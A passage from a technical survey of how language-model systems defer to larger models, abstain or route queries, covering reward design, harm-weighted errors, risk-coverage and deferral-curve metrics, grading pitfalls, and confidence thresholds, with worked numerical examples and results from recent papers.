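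Bradley-Terry coefficients give a size to each difference between replies, but that size depends on how often people choose one reply over the other, not on how much better it is. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with it, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would give both improvements the same size.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for the better reply, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labellers said this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better reply. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. However, the first model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of label it was tested on, and nobody actually paid. The result therefore shows that the amounts carry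 information, but not that they are accurate.

Willingness to pay suits deferral well because it is in the same unit as the cost of a call. If customers would pay 5 cents for the better reply, a 2-cent call is worth making. However, Whitfill and Slocum rescale each labeller's amounts to make them comparable across people, which removes the currency, so an operator would have to keep the original amounts. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform for comparing routers, avoids converting preferences into money. It plots preference scores against cost and shows which routers no other router beats on both, leaving the operator to choose among them.

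### Three drafts under three scores

Errors also differ in how much harm they do, but a win rate counts every loss the same. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to grade work by GPT-5, a 2025 model, that had lost to a human professional's. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

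Suppose the shop's small model has drafted replies to three customers. The draft about returning a gift is correct but clumsy. The one about a double charge leaves out how to get the refund. The one about charging a battery reads well but recommends an unsafe charger, which many readers would not notice. The large model would fix all three. The figures are invented, and the harm points represent how much the errors would harm the customer and the shop.

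| Query | Quality of draft | Quality of large model's reply | Readers who prefer the large model's reply | Harm points in draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0.80 | 0.88 | 90% | 0 |
| Double charge | 0.45 | 0.85 | 80% | 1 |
| Battery | 0.70 | 0.90 | 60% | 50 |

Each call costs 2 cents and the shop has 2 cents to spend, so it can defer one query. The table below gives the average result over all three queries. The win rate compares the delivered replies with the small model's drafts, and a draft the system keeps counts as a tie, or half a win.

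| Query deferred | Average quality | Win rate | Harm points per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 50% | 17.0 |
| Gift | 0.68 | **63%** | 17.0 |
| Double charge | **0.78** | 60% | 16.7 |
| Battery | 0.72 | 53% | **0.3** |

Deferring the double-charge query raises average quality the most, deferring the gift query raises the win rate the most, and deferring the battery query reduces harm the most. A router trained on the win rate would spend the shop's money improving a gift reply that was already correct, while the uncorrected battery reply led a customer to buy the wrong charger.

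If the shop pays per call instead of having a fixed budget, deciding when to call requires knowing how much a point is worth, as well as the average quality. A 2-cent call is justified only for the double charge if a full point is worth 8 cents, but for all three if it is worth 30 cents.

Harm is hard to price, so Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests reporting the break-even point, which is how bad an error must be to change the decision. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Similarly, a cascade that saves 1.2 cents per query compared with always using the large model, but makes three more errors per thousand queries, is worth running if each error costs less than $4. Readers can compare that figure with their own estimate. The method works best when errors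 are similarly severe, because a single break-even point is not very informative for a mixture of typing mistakes and unsafe chargers.

### When the helper sees the draft

The formula treats the helper's quality as fixed, but a person who takes over a query often starts from the model's draft. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time this takes when an expert reviews the draft and redoes the task if the draft is not good enough:

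expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H.

M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the share of drafts good enough to use, estimated by the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 produced drafts about 90 times faster than the experts worked, but with w = 39%, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. Drafts save time only if w · H exceeds M + R, which requires a win rate above about 28% here. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so checking its drafts first would have slowed the experts down.

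An expert can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and many drafts that lose the comparison are usable, so the estimate is pessimistic in that respect. But it is optimistic in assuming that the reviewer spots every bad draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Lijo tested what happens when an AI reviewer trusts a draft too much. The drafts were short company briefs containing nine figures each. When the reviewer's instructions gave a tenth of the drafter's true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. The experiment does not show how people behave, but Lijo also discusses a study of consultants who used a model on a task just beyond the model's abilities. They finished faster than colleagues without it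 but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

A developer should therefore measure the helper's quality on queries presented the way the system will present them. Scores from employees working alone would not show whether they do worse with a bad draft than with none. If they do, the system should hide the draft when it defers.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

A question to the user has almost no quality of its own, because its value lies in the replies that follow. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore train a model on the expected score of the whole conversation. The score is

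S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J.

S measures how well the final result matches the user's goal, for example whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and J is a language model's rating from 0 to 1 of how engaging the conversation was. To estimate the score of one reply, a second language model plays a user with a goal the assistant can't see and continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. Training then favours the replies whose continuations score highest.

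In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply provides code immediately, based on a guess about what the user wants, while another asks about the details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. Both replies score zero on the result alone, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Once the conversation continues for two or three turns, the question scores much higher, because the user's answers lead to code that works.

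Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person used the trained model, the untrained model, or the untrained model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model, and cut the time by 15.6% compared with the prompted one. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, so the time saved did not come merely from asking more.

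These are good results, and they come from real users, which is rare in this field. The interactivity gains in simulated tests are weaker evidence, because the reward already included a language model's rating of much the same thing. On a separate set of questions, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but lowered the share of clear questions it answered directly from 90% to 72%. The penalty for extra text may have been too low for users who just want an answer.

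### How much of the evidence comes from long text

Most research on deferral still uses short answers and mathematics. Gupta and colleagues report results on 17 datasets, of which 14 involve classification, multiple choice or short answers and three involve translation. Goren and colleagues observe that most research on uncertainty in generated text also uses short outputs, of a few tokens.

Training a model to defer depends even more on being able to score answers, because the reward has to be computed for a very large number of replies. In *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a small model on a phone or similar device to solve problems and to call a cloud model when it can't. The small model earns the most reward for answering correctly itself, and less for calling the cloud model, provided that the cloud model answers correctly.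 This works for reasoning benchmarks, where a program can check the result, but a reply to an angry customer has no comparable result to check.

Some cascades do handle free-form text. *KiC* (2025) compares the keywords in several replies from a cheap model to decide whether to call GPT-4. On three benchmarks, it kept 97.5% of GPT-4's accuracy and cut costs by 29% on average. Its main measure is still accuracy, though, so we learn little about replies that are partly right. Soiffer and colleagues' method did well on translation and summaries, but on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 0.750 against 0.776 for token probabilities, perhaps because small models can agree on a wrong fact.

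*FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the graded formula on long text. It writes a report in sections and decides for each one whether to stop at a quick sketch, check it with one round of searching, or run a full research process that costs about four times as much as the check. The same language model does the extra work with more searching, rather than handing it to a larger model, but the decision is the same. A small model reads the sketch and predicts how much the quality will rise. At low budgets, spending according to these predictions improved quality up to four times as much as spending at random.

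Jiang and colleagues scored quality in five ways, and a weighted sum of the scores had a 0.58 correlation with ratings from 100 people. The raters' agreement with one another was also only moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They gave the full version the top rating most often, but preferred the sketch for a fair number of sections.

The predictions were most accurate for organisation, which the full process improved least. The correlation between the predicted and actual gain was 0.87, but the average score rose only from 4.66 to 4.90 out of 5. For factual accuracy, the correlation was 0.28, and the score rose from 0.60 to 0.75 out of 1. A poorly organised sketch is easy to recognise from the text alone, but checking its facts usually requires the search that the system is trying to avoid.

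## Measuring how well a system abstains and defers

Even when every reply has a score, two systems are hard to compare if they answer different shares of their queries. A cautious system makes fewer mistakes partly because it answers fewer queries. Researchers therefore compare systems across the whole range of thresholds, or at the same share of answered queries.

### The risk–coverage curve and its area

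The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold becomes more lenient. We can draw it for the ten queries in the first section by ranking the small model's answers from most to least confident, then keeping one more answer at a time.

| Answers kept | Latest answer | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
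| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | wrong | 2 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 7 | right | 2 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 8 | wrong | 3 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 9 | wrong | 4 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong | 5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the ten selective risks, 2.39 / 10 = 0.24, and lower is better. With the same five mistakes, a perfect ranking would score 0.18 and a random one 0.50 on average. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage.

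Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives too much weight to confident mistakes. The first rows cover very few answers, so an early error raises the risk sharply, and it also counts in every later row. If the most confident answer were wrong instead of the fourth, the AURC would rise from 0.24 to 0.42.

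Their alternative uses the last column, which divides the errors by all the queries, including those the system rejects. They call this the generalised risk and the area under its curve the AUGRC. If a is the model's accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here that holds for 22 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.88. AUGRC is 0.155, the sum of 0.03 from imperfect ranking and 0.125 from the model's mistakes. If the most confident answer were wrong instead of the fourth most confident, AUGRC would rise only to 0.185.

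When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC favoured a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The confident "mistakes" that decided the comparison were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled images. Selective risk is still the right metric for an operator who has already fixed a threshold, because customers want to know how likely the answers they receive are to be wrong.

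### Curves for graded text

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) proposed the quality-versus-abstention curve for text whose quality is graded. The curve shows the average quality of the remaining outputs after the system withholds a given share of them, starting with those it rates least reliable. They scored translations with BLEURT and each summary by the median of three human ratings from 1 to 5.

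In their translation results, a score for how unusual the input was worked better than the model's token probabilities when the system withheld more than about 65% of its outputs, and worse below that. The area under the whole curve includes performance above 65%, which is irrelevant to an operator who would never withhold that many translations.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) puts such areas on a common scale:

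PRR = (area for the method − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection).

According to *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 1 means perfect rejection, 0 means random rejection, and a negative value means the model is more uncertain about its right answers than its wrong ones. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) notes that PRR works with continuous quality scores, whereas AUROC needs each output to be labeled right or wrong.

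Papers calculate PRR over different parts of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* covers only the first half, since rejecting more than half of all outputs is rarely practical. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) covers the first 10% for one dataset and the first 30% for another, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers the whole curve. For the ten queries above, PRR is 0.81 over the whole curve, 0.73 over the first half and a perfect 1.00 over the first 30%, because the three least confident answers are all wrong. PRR values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they cover the same part of the curve.

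### Comparing systems at matched coverage

Many studies of trained abstention report a single score instead of a curve. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two models to show why this is a problem. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives correct answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%.

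Scores computed over all questions implicitly assign a value to abstaining. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. Accuracy minus hallucination rate counts it as halfway between the two. A model can lower its hallucination rate just by withholding answers at random. Accuracy on only the answered questions avoids assigning a value to abstaining, but it doesn't reflect how many questions the model left unanswered.

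Zhang and colleagues address this by comparing risk at matched coverage. A model trained to abstain usually has one fixed coverage, so they adjust the other system's threshold until it answers the same share of questions, then compare error rates. In the example, the second model might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. If so, it abstains as well as the first and can answer far more questions when asked to. This comparison also let them distinguish better answers from better abstention (see the section on training the model to say it does not know).

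Comparing systems at matched coverage shows which is better at that coverage, but which coverage an operator should choose depends on the payoffs. At their original settings, the 5% model is worth more than the 80% model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 8.4 times the reward for a right one.

### Forcing an answer after an abstention

A model that says "I don't know" leaves no answer to grade, so nobody can tell whether it was right to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) solve this by requiring the model to give its best guess after each abstention and grading that guess. Their prompt, also called I-CALM, contains a request for a confidence score, the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and principles such as honesty and humility.

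The error capture rate is the share of all wrong answers, including wrong guesses, that the model withheld. Correct answer retention is the share of all right answers that it gave at the first step. The combined score is the sum of the two minus 1, which is 1 for perfect abstention and 0 on average for random abstention. The results below are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

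| Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Error capture | Correct answers retained | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% | 0.345 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% | 0.482 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% | 0.444 |

The simple prompt has the lowest error rate but the worst combined score, because it makes the model withhold more than half of the correct answers. The threshold also beats I-CALM here at the same coverage. I-CALM's combined score was 28.7% higher than the strongest baseline's at matched coverage, averaged over three models.

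The forced guess is a useful addition, but it only estimates what the model would have said. A model that has just declined to answer may guess more carelessly than one asked to answer from the start.

### The deferral curve and the recovered gap

When a system defers to another model, the natural plot is the deferral curve, which shows the whole system's quality against its cost. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, draw it by varying the budget and finding the best router for each one. At one end the router always picks the cheapest model, and at the other it can always pick the most expensive. For a cascade, the second end is further to the right because the cost of the small model is added.

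The table below gives part of the curve for the ten queries, now without abstention. The system defers its least confident answers first.

| Share deferred | Right, deferring by confidence | Right on average, deferring at random | Right, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 30% | 6 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 40% | 5 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 100% | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Random deferral gives a straight line between the two models. The confidence rule falls below that line at 40%, where it defers query 7 and loses a correct answer.

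Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, summarise such curves by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (system's quality − small model's quality) / (large model's quality − small model's quality).

A system that always calls the large model has a perfect PGR of 1 and saves nothing, so Ong and colleagues average PGR over all deferral rates from 0% to 100% and call the result APGR. They also report the smallest share of queries that must go to the large model to recover a chosen part of the gap. In the ten queries, sending 30% to the large model recovers the whole gap.

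Under the APGR formula in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), random routing scores 0.5, because it recovers 10% of the gap with 10% of the calls, 20% with 20%, and so on. The paper nevertheless describes 0 as random routing and 1 as oracle routing. Scores can also exceed 1, because a system can beat the large model by keeping the small model's answers where the large one fails. One of the paper's model pairs scored 1.155.

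That pair also had a gap of only 7 points. Dividing by a small gap makes the ratio unstable, so Gorbett and Jana excluded pairs with small gaps from their averages. In the ten queries, one more mistake by the large model would reduce the gap to zero and leave PGR undefined.

Other summary metrics use monetary cost directly. *R2-Router* (2026) reports the cost at which a router matches the most accurate single model, counting both input and output tokens. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) calculates every router's area over the same range of costs, so a router can't look better only because its curve covers a different range. Both also report peak quality, which doesn't account for cost.

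### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A deferral score might predict that the small model is wrong, that the large model is right, or that deferring would correct a wrong answer. In the ten queries, deferring corrects only three of the small model's five mistakes. The small model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.88 for the first target, 0.79 for the second and 0.57 for the third. Reporting only the 0.88 would mislead readers about how well the score can choose which queries to send to the large model.

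Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured all three on real models. Their main signal was a simple form of semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers from the small model, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how widely the answers spread across the groups. The small model was Gemma-3 1B and the large one was Gemma-3 12B. The test used 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

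| Target | Semantic entropy | Token confidence | Difficulty of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model is wrong | 0.871 | 0.647 | 0.649 |
| Deferring fixes the answer | 0.734 | 0.648 | 0.522 |
| Large model is wrong | 0.639 | 0.490 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy is much better at finding the small model's mistakes than at finding the mistakes that the large model can fix. When both models fail on a hard problem, the small model's answers look just as scattered as on a problem that the large model would solve. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that the second row is an unfair test for a signal computed only from the small model. That is reasonable when comparing ways to measure uncertainty, but the second row is closer to what an operator wants from deferral. Even that target treats pointless calls the same as harmful ones, such as those on queries 3 and 7, where the large model would replace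 a right answer with a wrong one.

The last column is a control for difficulty. On an artificial arithmetic test of 96 items, semantic entropy scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs at finding the small model's mistakes, nearly as high as on GSM8K. A simple program that counted digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830, so the ten samples added nothing that the question didn't already show. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat the difficulty measure, even though that measure used the number of steps in the reference solution, which a live system would not have.

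The same control explained how well Pishehvar and colleagues could predict the large model's success from its record on similar past questions. This method had an AUROC of 0.908 on 60 arithmetic items, but similar questions in that set were nearly always equally difficult. The AUROC fell to 0.518 on 100 GSM8K problems, where similar wording indicated little about difficulty. The researchers had predicted this drop before running the test.

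The study's samples are small, and small samples can give misleading scores. In a pilot with 15 items, token confidence scored 0.857 at finding the small model's mistakes, but with 96 items it scored 0.431 and 0.433, worse than chance. Sampling new answers to the same 96 questions changed the score for semantic entropy by 0.037, so the researchers treat differences below 0.04 as noise. On a second GSM8K sample of 150 problems, the score was 0.863 for finding the small model's mistakes, close to the first result, but only 0.648 for finding answers that deferring would fix. The positive finding rests on one dataset and one pair of models.

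### The baselines a claim needs

On the 250 GSM8K problems, the cascade was right 52.8% of the time when it deferred 56% of the queries. Interpreting that accuracy requires baselines. The small model alone was right on 37.2%, but any system that often calls a better model should beat that. Random deferral at the same rate reached 43.5%, so choosing which queries to defer added 9.3 points. The cascade also beat the large model alone, which reached 48.4%. An oracle would have reached 57.2%. Since 56% was the best of the deferral rates tested on these problems, a new sample would probably show a somewhat smaller gain.

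The oracle's lead over the large model equals the share of queries that only the small model gets right. On the arithmetic test this lead was 2.1 points, so no deferral rule could have been much more accurate than always calling the large model. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend checking the lead before running an experiment. The check is useful and takes little work, but a small lead rules out only a large gain in accuracy, and a cascade that matches the large model's accuracy at half the cost is still worth having.

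With more than two models, the comparison should include the best fixed model, which may not be the largest. Developers should choose it on separate data, because choosing it on the test questions adds uncertainty to the comparison. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) found that the oracle beat the best of eight models by 9.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The usual 95% interval for this lead ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points, but an interval that accounted for the choice of model ran from 1.6 to 18.1.

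An oracle can also score far above what any router can achieve, because it benefits from lucky guesses. If two models guess at random on four-option questions, at least one is right 44% of the time, so the oracle scores 44%, but no router can do better than 25%. Shihab and colleagues found that the best routers they tested recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's lead over the best fixed model (see the section on learned routers).

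The always-large baseline must be measured on every query. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), the strongest tier of models succeeded on 80% of 30 tasks, but on only 57% of the seven tasks that any router sent to it, so measuring only those seven would underestimate the large model. The same study generated new answers at each threshold, so success rates and costs could differ between two thresholds even when the routing was identical. Storing one answer per model and query and reusing it at every threshold removes this noise.

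### When the grading is wrong

Exact-match grading accepts a reply only if its text is identical to the reference, so "Canberra, Australia" is marked wrong if the reference is "Canberra". Looser grading can also reject correct replies. For PopQA, Pishehvar and colleagues used a program that searched the reply for the right answer, but an earlier step had deleted everything except the last sentence. A reply that identified a politician in its first sentence and described his career in the second was therefore marked wrong. In a small preliminary test, grading the full text raised the large model's accuracy from 12% to 28% and the small model's from 4% to 12%. The apparent benefit of calling the large model was 8 points with the bug and 16 without it.

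Errors like these do more damage when they are related to the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. The probability of a whole reply falls with every extra token, so long replies look uncertain. One common version of ROUGE-L also gives long replies lower scores, so they look wrong. The confidence score then appears to predict mistakes because both measures partly reflect length.

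Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven ways of grading replies, on four datasets and four models. The ranking of the methods changed with the grading. Using the length of the reply as the uncertainty score did well under graders based on word overlap, but came last when language models did the grading. Random grading errors would not have this effect, because they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them.

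Language-model judges agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 replies. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, provided researchers check them against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model to grade the answers and to produce the confidence score, because its mistakes in the two roles may coincide. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes a check against human labels, with 150 replies for each type of question. The judge agreed closely with the labels, although they came from a single annotator.

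A noisy judge is a particular problem for AURC. If a judge wrongly rejected the most confident of the ten answers, AURC would rise from 0.24 to 0.53. Having a person read the most confident "errors" is therefore worthwhile before trusting a difference between two methods.

### Costs missing from the curve

A deferral curve can look good because its cost axis leaves something out. *RouterArena* (2025), a platform for comparing routers, reports that routers themselves can add enough delay to break a service's promised response times. Methods that sample several answers have a larger hidden cost, because they pay for every sample even when they keep the small model's answer. If a method draws k samples, defers a share r of the queries, and each call to the large model costs γ times as much as one small-model sample, the cascade is cheaper than always calling the large model only when

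k + rγ < γ, that is, when γ > k / (1 − r).

With ten samples from the small model and 56% of queries deferred, a cascade breaks even only if the large model costs about 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues put the actual ratio at about 12, based on the models' sizes. Their cascade therefore cost 16.7 units per query, where one unit is the cost of one small-model sample. That is 39% more than sending every query to the large model. With five samples and 55% of queries deferred, the cascade cost 11.6 units and solved 52.0% of the problems, making it cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone.

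## Confidence thresholds and when they are enough

A confidence threshold works well only if its score takes little compute to calculate and ranks queries so that the system calls the large model where it helps.

### Six kinds of score and what they cost

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so getting the probability of its answer takes almost no extra computation. Developers take the logarithm of each token's probability and add or average the results. They can also ask the model how confident it is. For stated confidence, the model writes a number such as 85% next to its answer. For P(True), developers give the model the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

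Agreement scores need several sampled answers. The simplest score counts how many of them match. Semantic entropy, which did well on school mathematics in the previous section, first groups the answers by meaning.

A probe, like IntroLM's output head, is a small classifier that takes the model's internal (hidden) state as input. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a probe with 2,305 parameters to predict whether an answer was right.

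Gorbett and Jana get their score from a second model, which reads the first model's answer without writing its own. The lower the probability the second model gives to the answer's tokens, the more likely the answer is to be wrong. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives the wrong year, 1942, for the United States' entry into the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability.

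| Score | What it requires | Extra cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Summed or averaged log-probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a second call |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One pass over the question and answer |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers, plus comparing their meanings for semantic entropy |
| Probe | Access to the hidden state, and labelled answers for training | Almost none |
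| Disagreement with a second model | The second model's token probabilities | One pass of the second model over the question and answer |

Alves and Vermeersch compared several confidence measures on a model with 2 billion parameters. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.88, and stated confidence was close to chance. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the answer alone, but 0.64 when averaged over the whole output, which included formatting and a longer explanation. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, which gives the model a passage containing the answer, and the probe transferred only modestly to other datasets.

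No confidence score is best for every model and task. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that on TriviaQA, semantic entropy beat a probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), but the probe won for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). Gorbett and Jana's disagreement score averaged 0.75 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy. On GSM8K it reached 0.62, compared with 0.90 for having the second model solve the problem and checking whether the two answers matched. But if the second model is the cascade's large model, this check requires the call that the cascade is meant to avoid.

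### Length bias

Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive. The table compares two invented replies from the small model and a third that guesses the date.

| Reply | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average of logs | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| Full sentence | 12 tokens at 0.95 | −0.62 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Full sentence, guessed date | 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.20 | −1.80 | −0.09 | 0.20 |

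The sum ranks the one-word reply above the first full sentence, although the model gave every word in that sentence a probability close to 1. Averaging corrects this but ranks the guessed date far above the one-word reply, because the high probabilities of 19 easy tokens outweigh the low probability of the only token that matters to the customer. The lowest token probability can be used to detect the guess.

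Gupta and colleagues found both biases in French-to-English translation. The sum mostly deferred long outputs, and the average mostly deferred short ones. The small model's longest translations often repeated themselves and were worth deferring, so the sum beat random deferral by 2.8% on this task, measured by the area under the deferral curve, while the average did 1.0% worse than random. On TriviaQA, the sum did 13% worse than random and the average did 3.6% better. The lowest token probability scored the same as the sum on both tasks, so it isn't reliable across tasks either. A developer has to test these scores on each task or learn a rule that combines them (see the section on learned routers).

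### When ranking by confidence is enough

The optimal rule defers when p₂ − p₁ exceeds the cost of a call, but a threshold uses only p₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that the threshold gives the same deferral curve as the optimal rule if p₁ and p₁ − p₂, the small model's advantage over the large one, rank queries in the same order. The rankings match whenever the large model is equally likely to be right on every query. They can also match when its accuracy varies, as in the first version of this invented example.

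| Query type | p₁ | p₂, general model | Gain | p₂, specialist | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Returns | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Technical faults | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Suppose each type makes up a third of the queries. The small model alone answers 60% correctly. With the general model, the gain from deferring rises as p₁ falls, so a threshold always defers the queries that gain most first. Deferring only technical faults raises accuracy to 77%, and deferring returns as well raises it to 85%. No other choice does better at either budget.

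The developer still has to find the cut-off from data, because it depends on both models. If a call costs 0.15, any cut-off between 0.60 and 0.90 gives the optimal decisions. If it costs 0.30, the cut-off must be between 0.30 and 0.60.

Now suppose the large model is specialised in shop policy and performs poorly on technical faults. The small model's confidence has not changed, so a threshold that defers one third of queries still sends the faults to the large model. Accuracy falls to 57%, which is worse than never deferring. Deferring the returns instead would give 68%, but no confidence threshold can defer the returns and keep the faults.

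Jitkrittum and colleagues produced this failure with image classifiers. They trained a small model on all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a larger model on every dog picture and a varying share of the rest. Taking the larger model's confidence into account added little when it was trained on all the pictures. But when its training included only 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, the threshold wasted calls to it on pictures that were not dogs.

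Label noise also breaks the condition. If some queries have essentially random labels, both models do no better than chance on them. The small model's confidence on these queries is low, so a threshold defers them early, but deferring them does not improve accuracy. When Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another image dataset, the threshold did worse than rules that could learn not to defer such inputs.

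In the third experiment, some classes had 500 training images and the rest only 50, while the test set had the same number of images for every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, so most of the gain from deferring to it came from those classes. The small model's confidence reflected the training data and did not indicate where deferring would help. A shop would face the same problem if a new product brought in many questions that were rare when it built its system.

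For language models, label noise may be the most relevant of the three cases. A general-purpose large model is seldom worse than the small one on a whole category of queries, but both fail on some hard queries, as in Pishehvar and colleagues' tests. On these queries, as on images with random labels, the small model's confidence is low, but deferring to the large model does not improve accuracy.

### Where thresholds fail on language models

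The proof concerns the true probability p₁, which real systems can only estimate with a confidence score. A threshold can therefore also fail because the score ranks answers badly, or because the same score means different things for different models.

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) shows how much the confidence scale can differ between models. In its system, a model gives a provisional answer with a stated confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system searches for relevant passages and the same model answers again. The best threshold on validation data was 1.0 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it sent 98.5% of GPT-5.5's questions to the search step and only 62.8% of Gemini's. An operator who changes models and keeps the old threshold could therefore pay a very different amount.

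Using confidence to choose which questions went to search worked better than choosing the same number at random. Across three model families, the system scored 0.483 with confidence and 0.459 with random choice on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. But confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63 for predicting which questions the search would help. Asking for it also made the system use 28% more tokens than always searching.

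Models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, tested whether a given cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones, using up to 1,500 MMLU questions for each of 33 models. Most models failed at a cut-off of 50 out of 100, because nearly every answer was above it, but most passed at 90 to 95. Asking models to choose between keeping and withdrawing an answer did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong ones.

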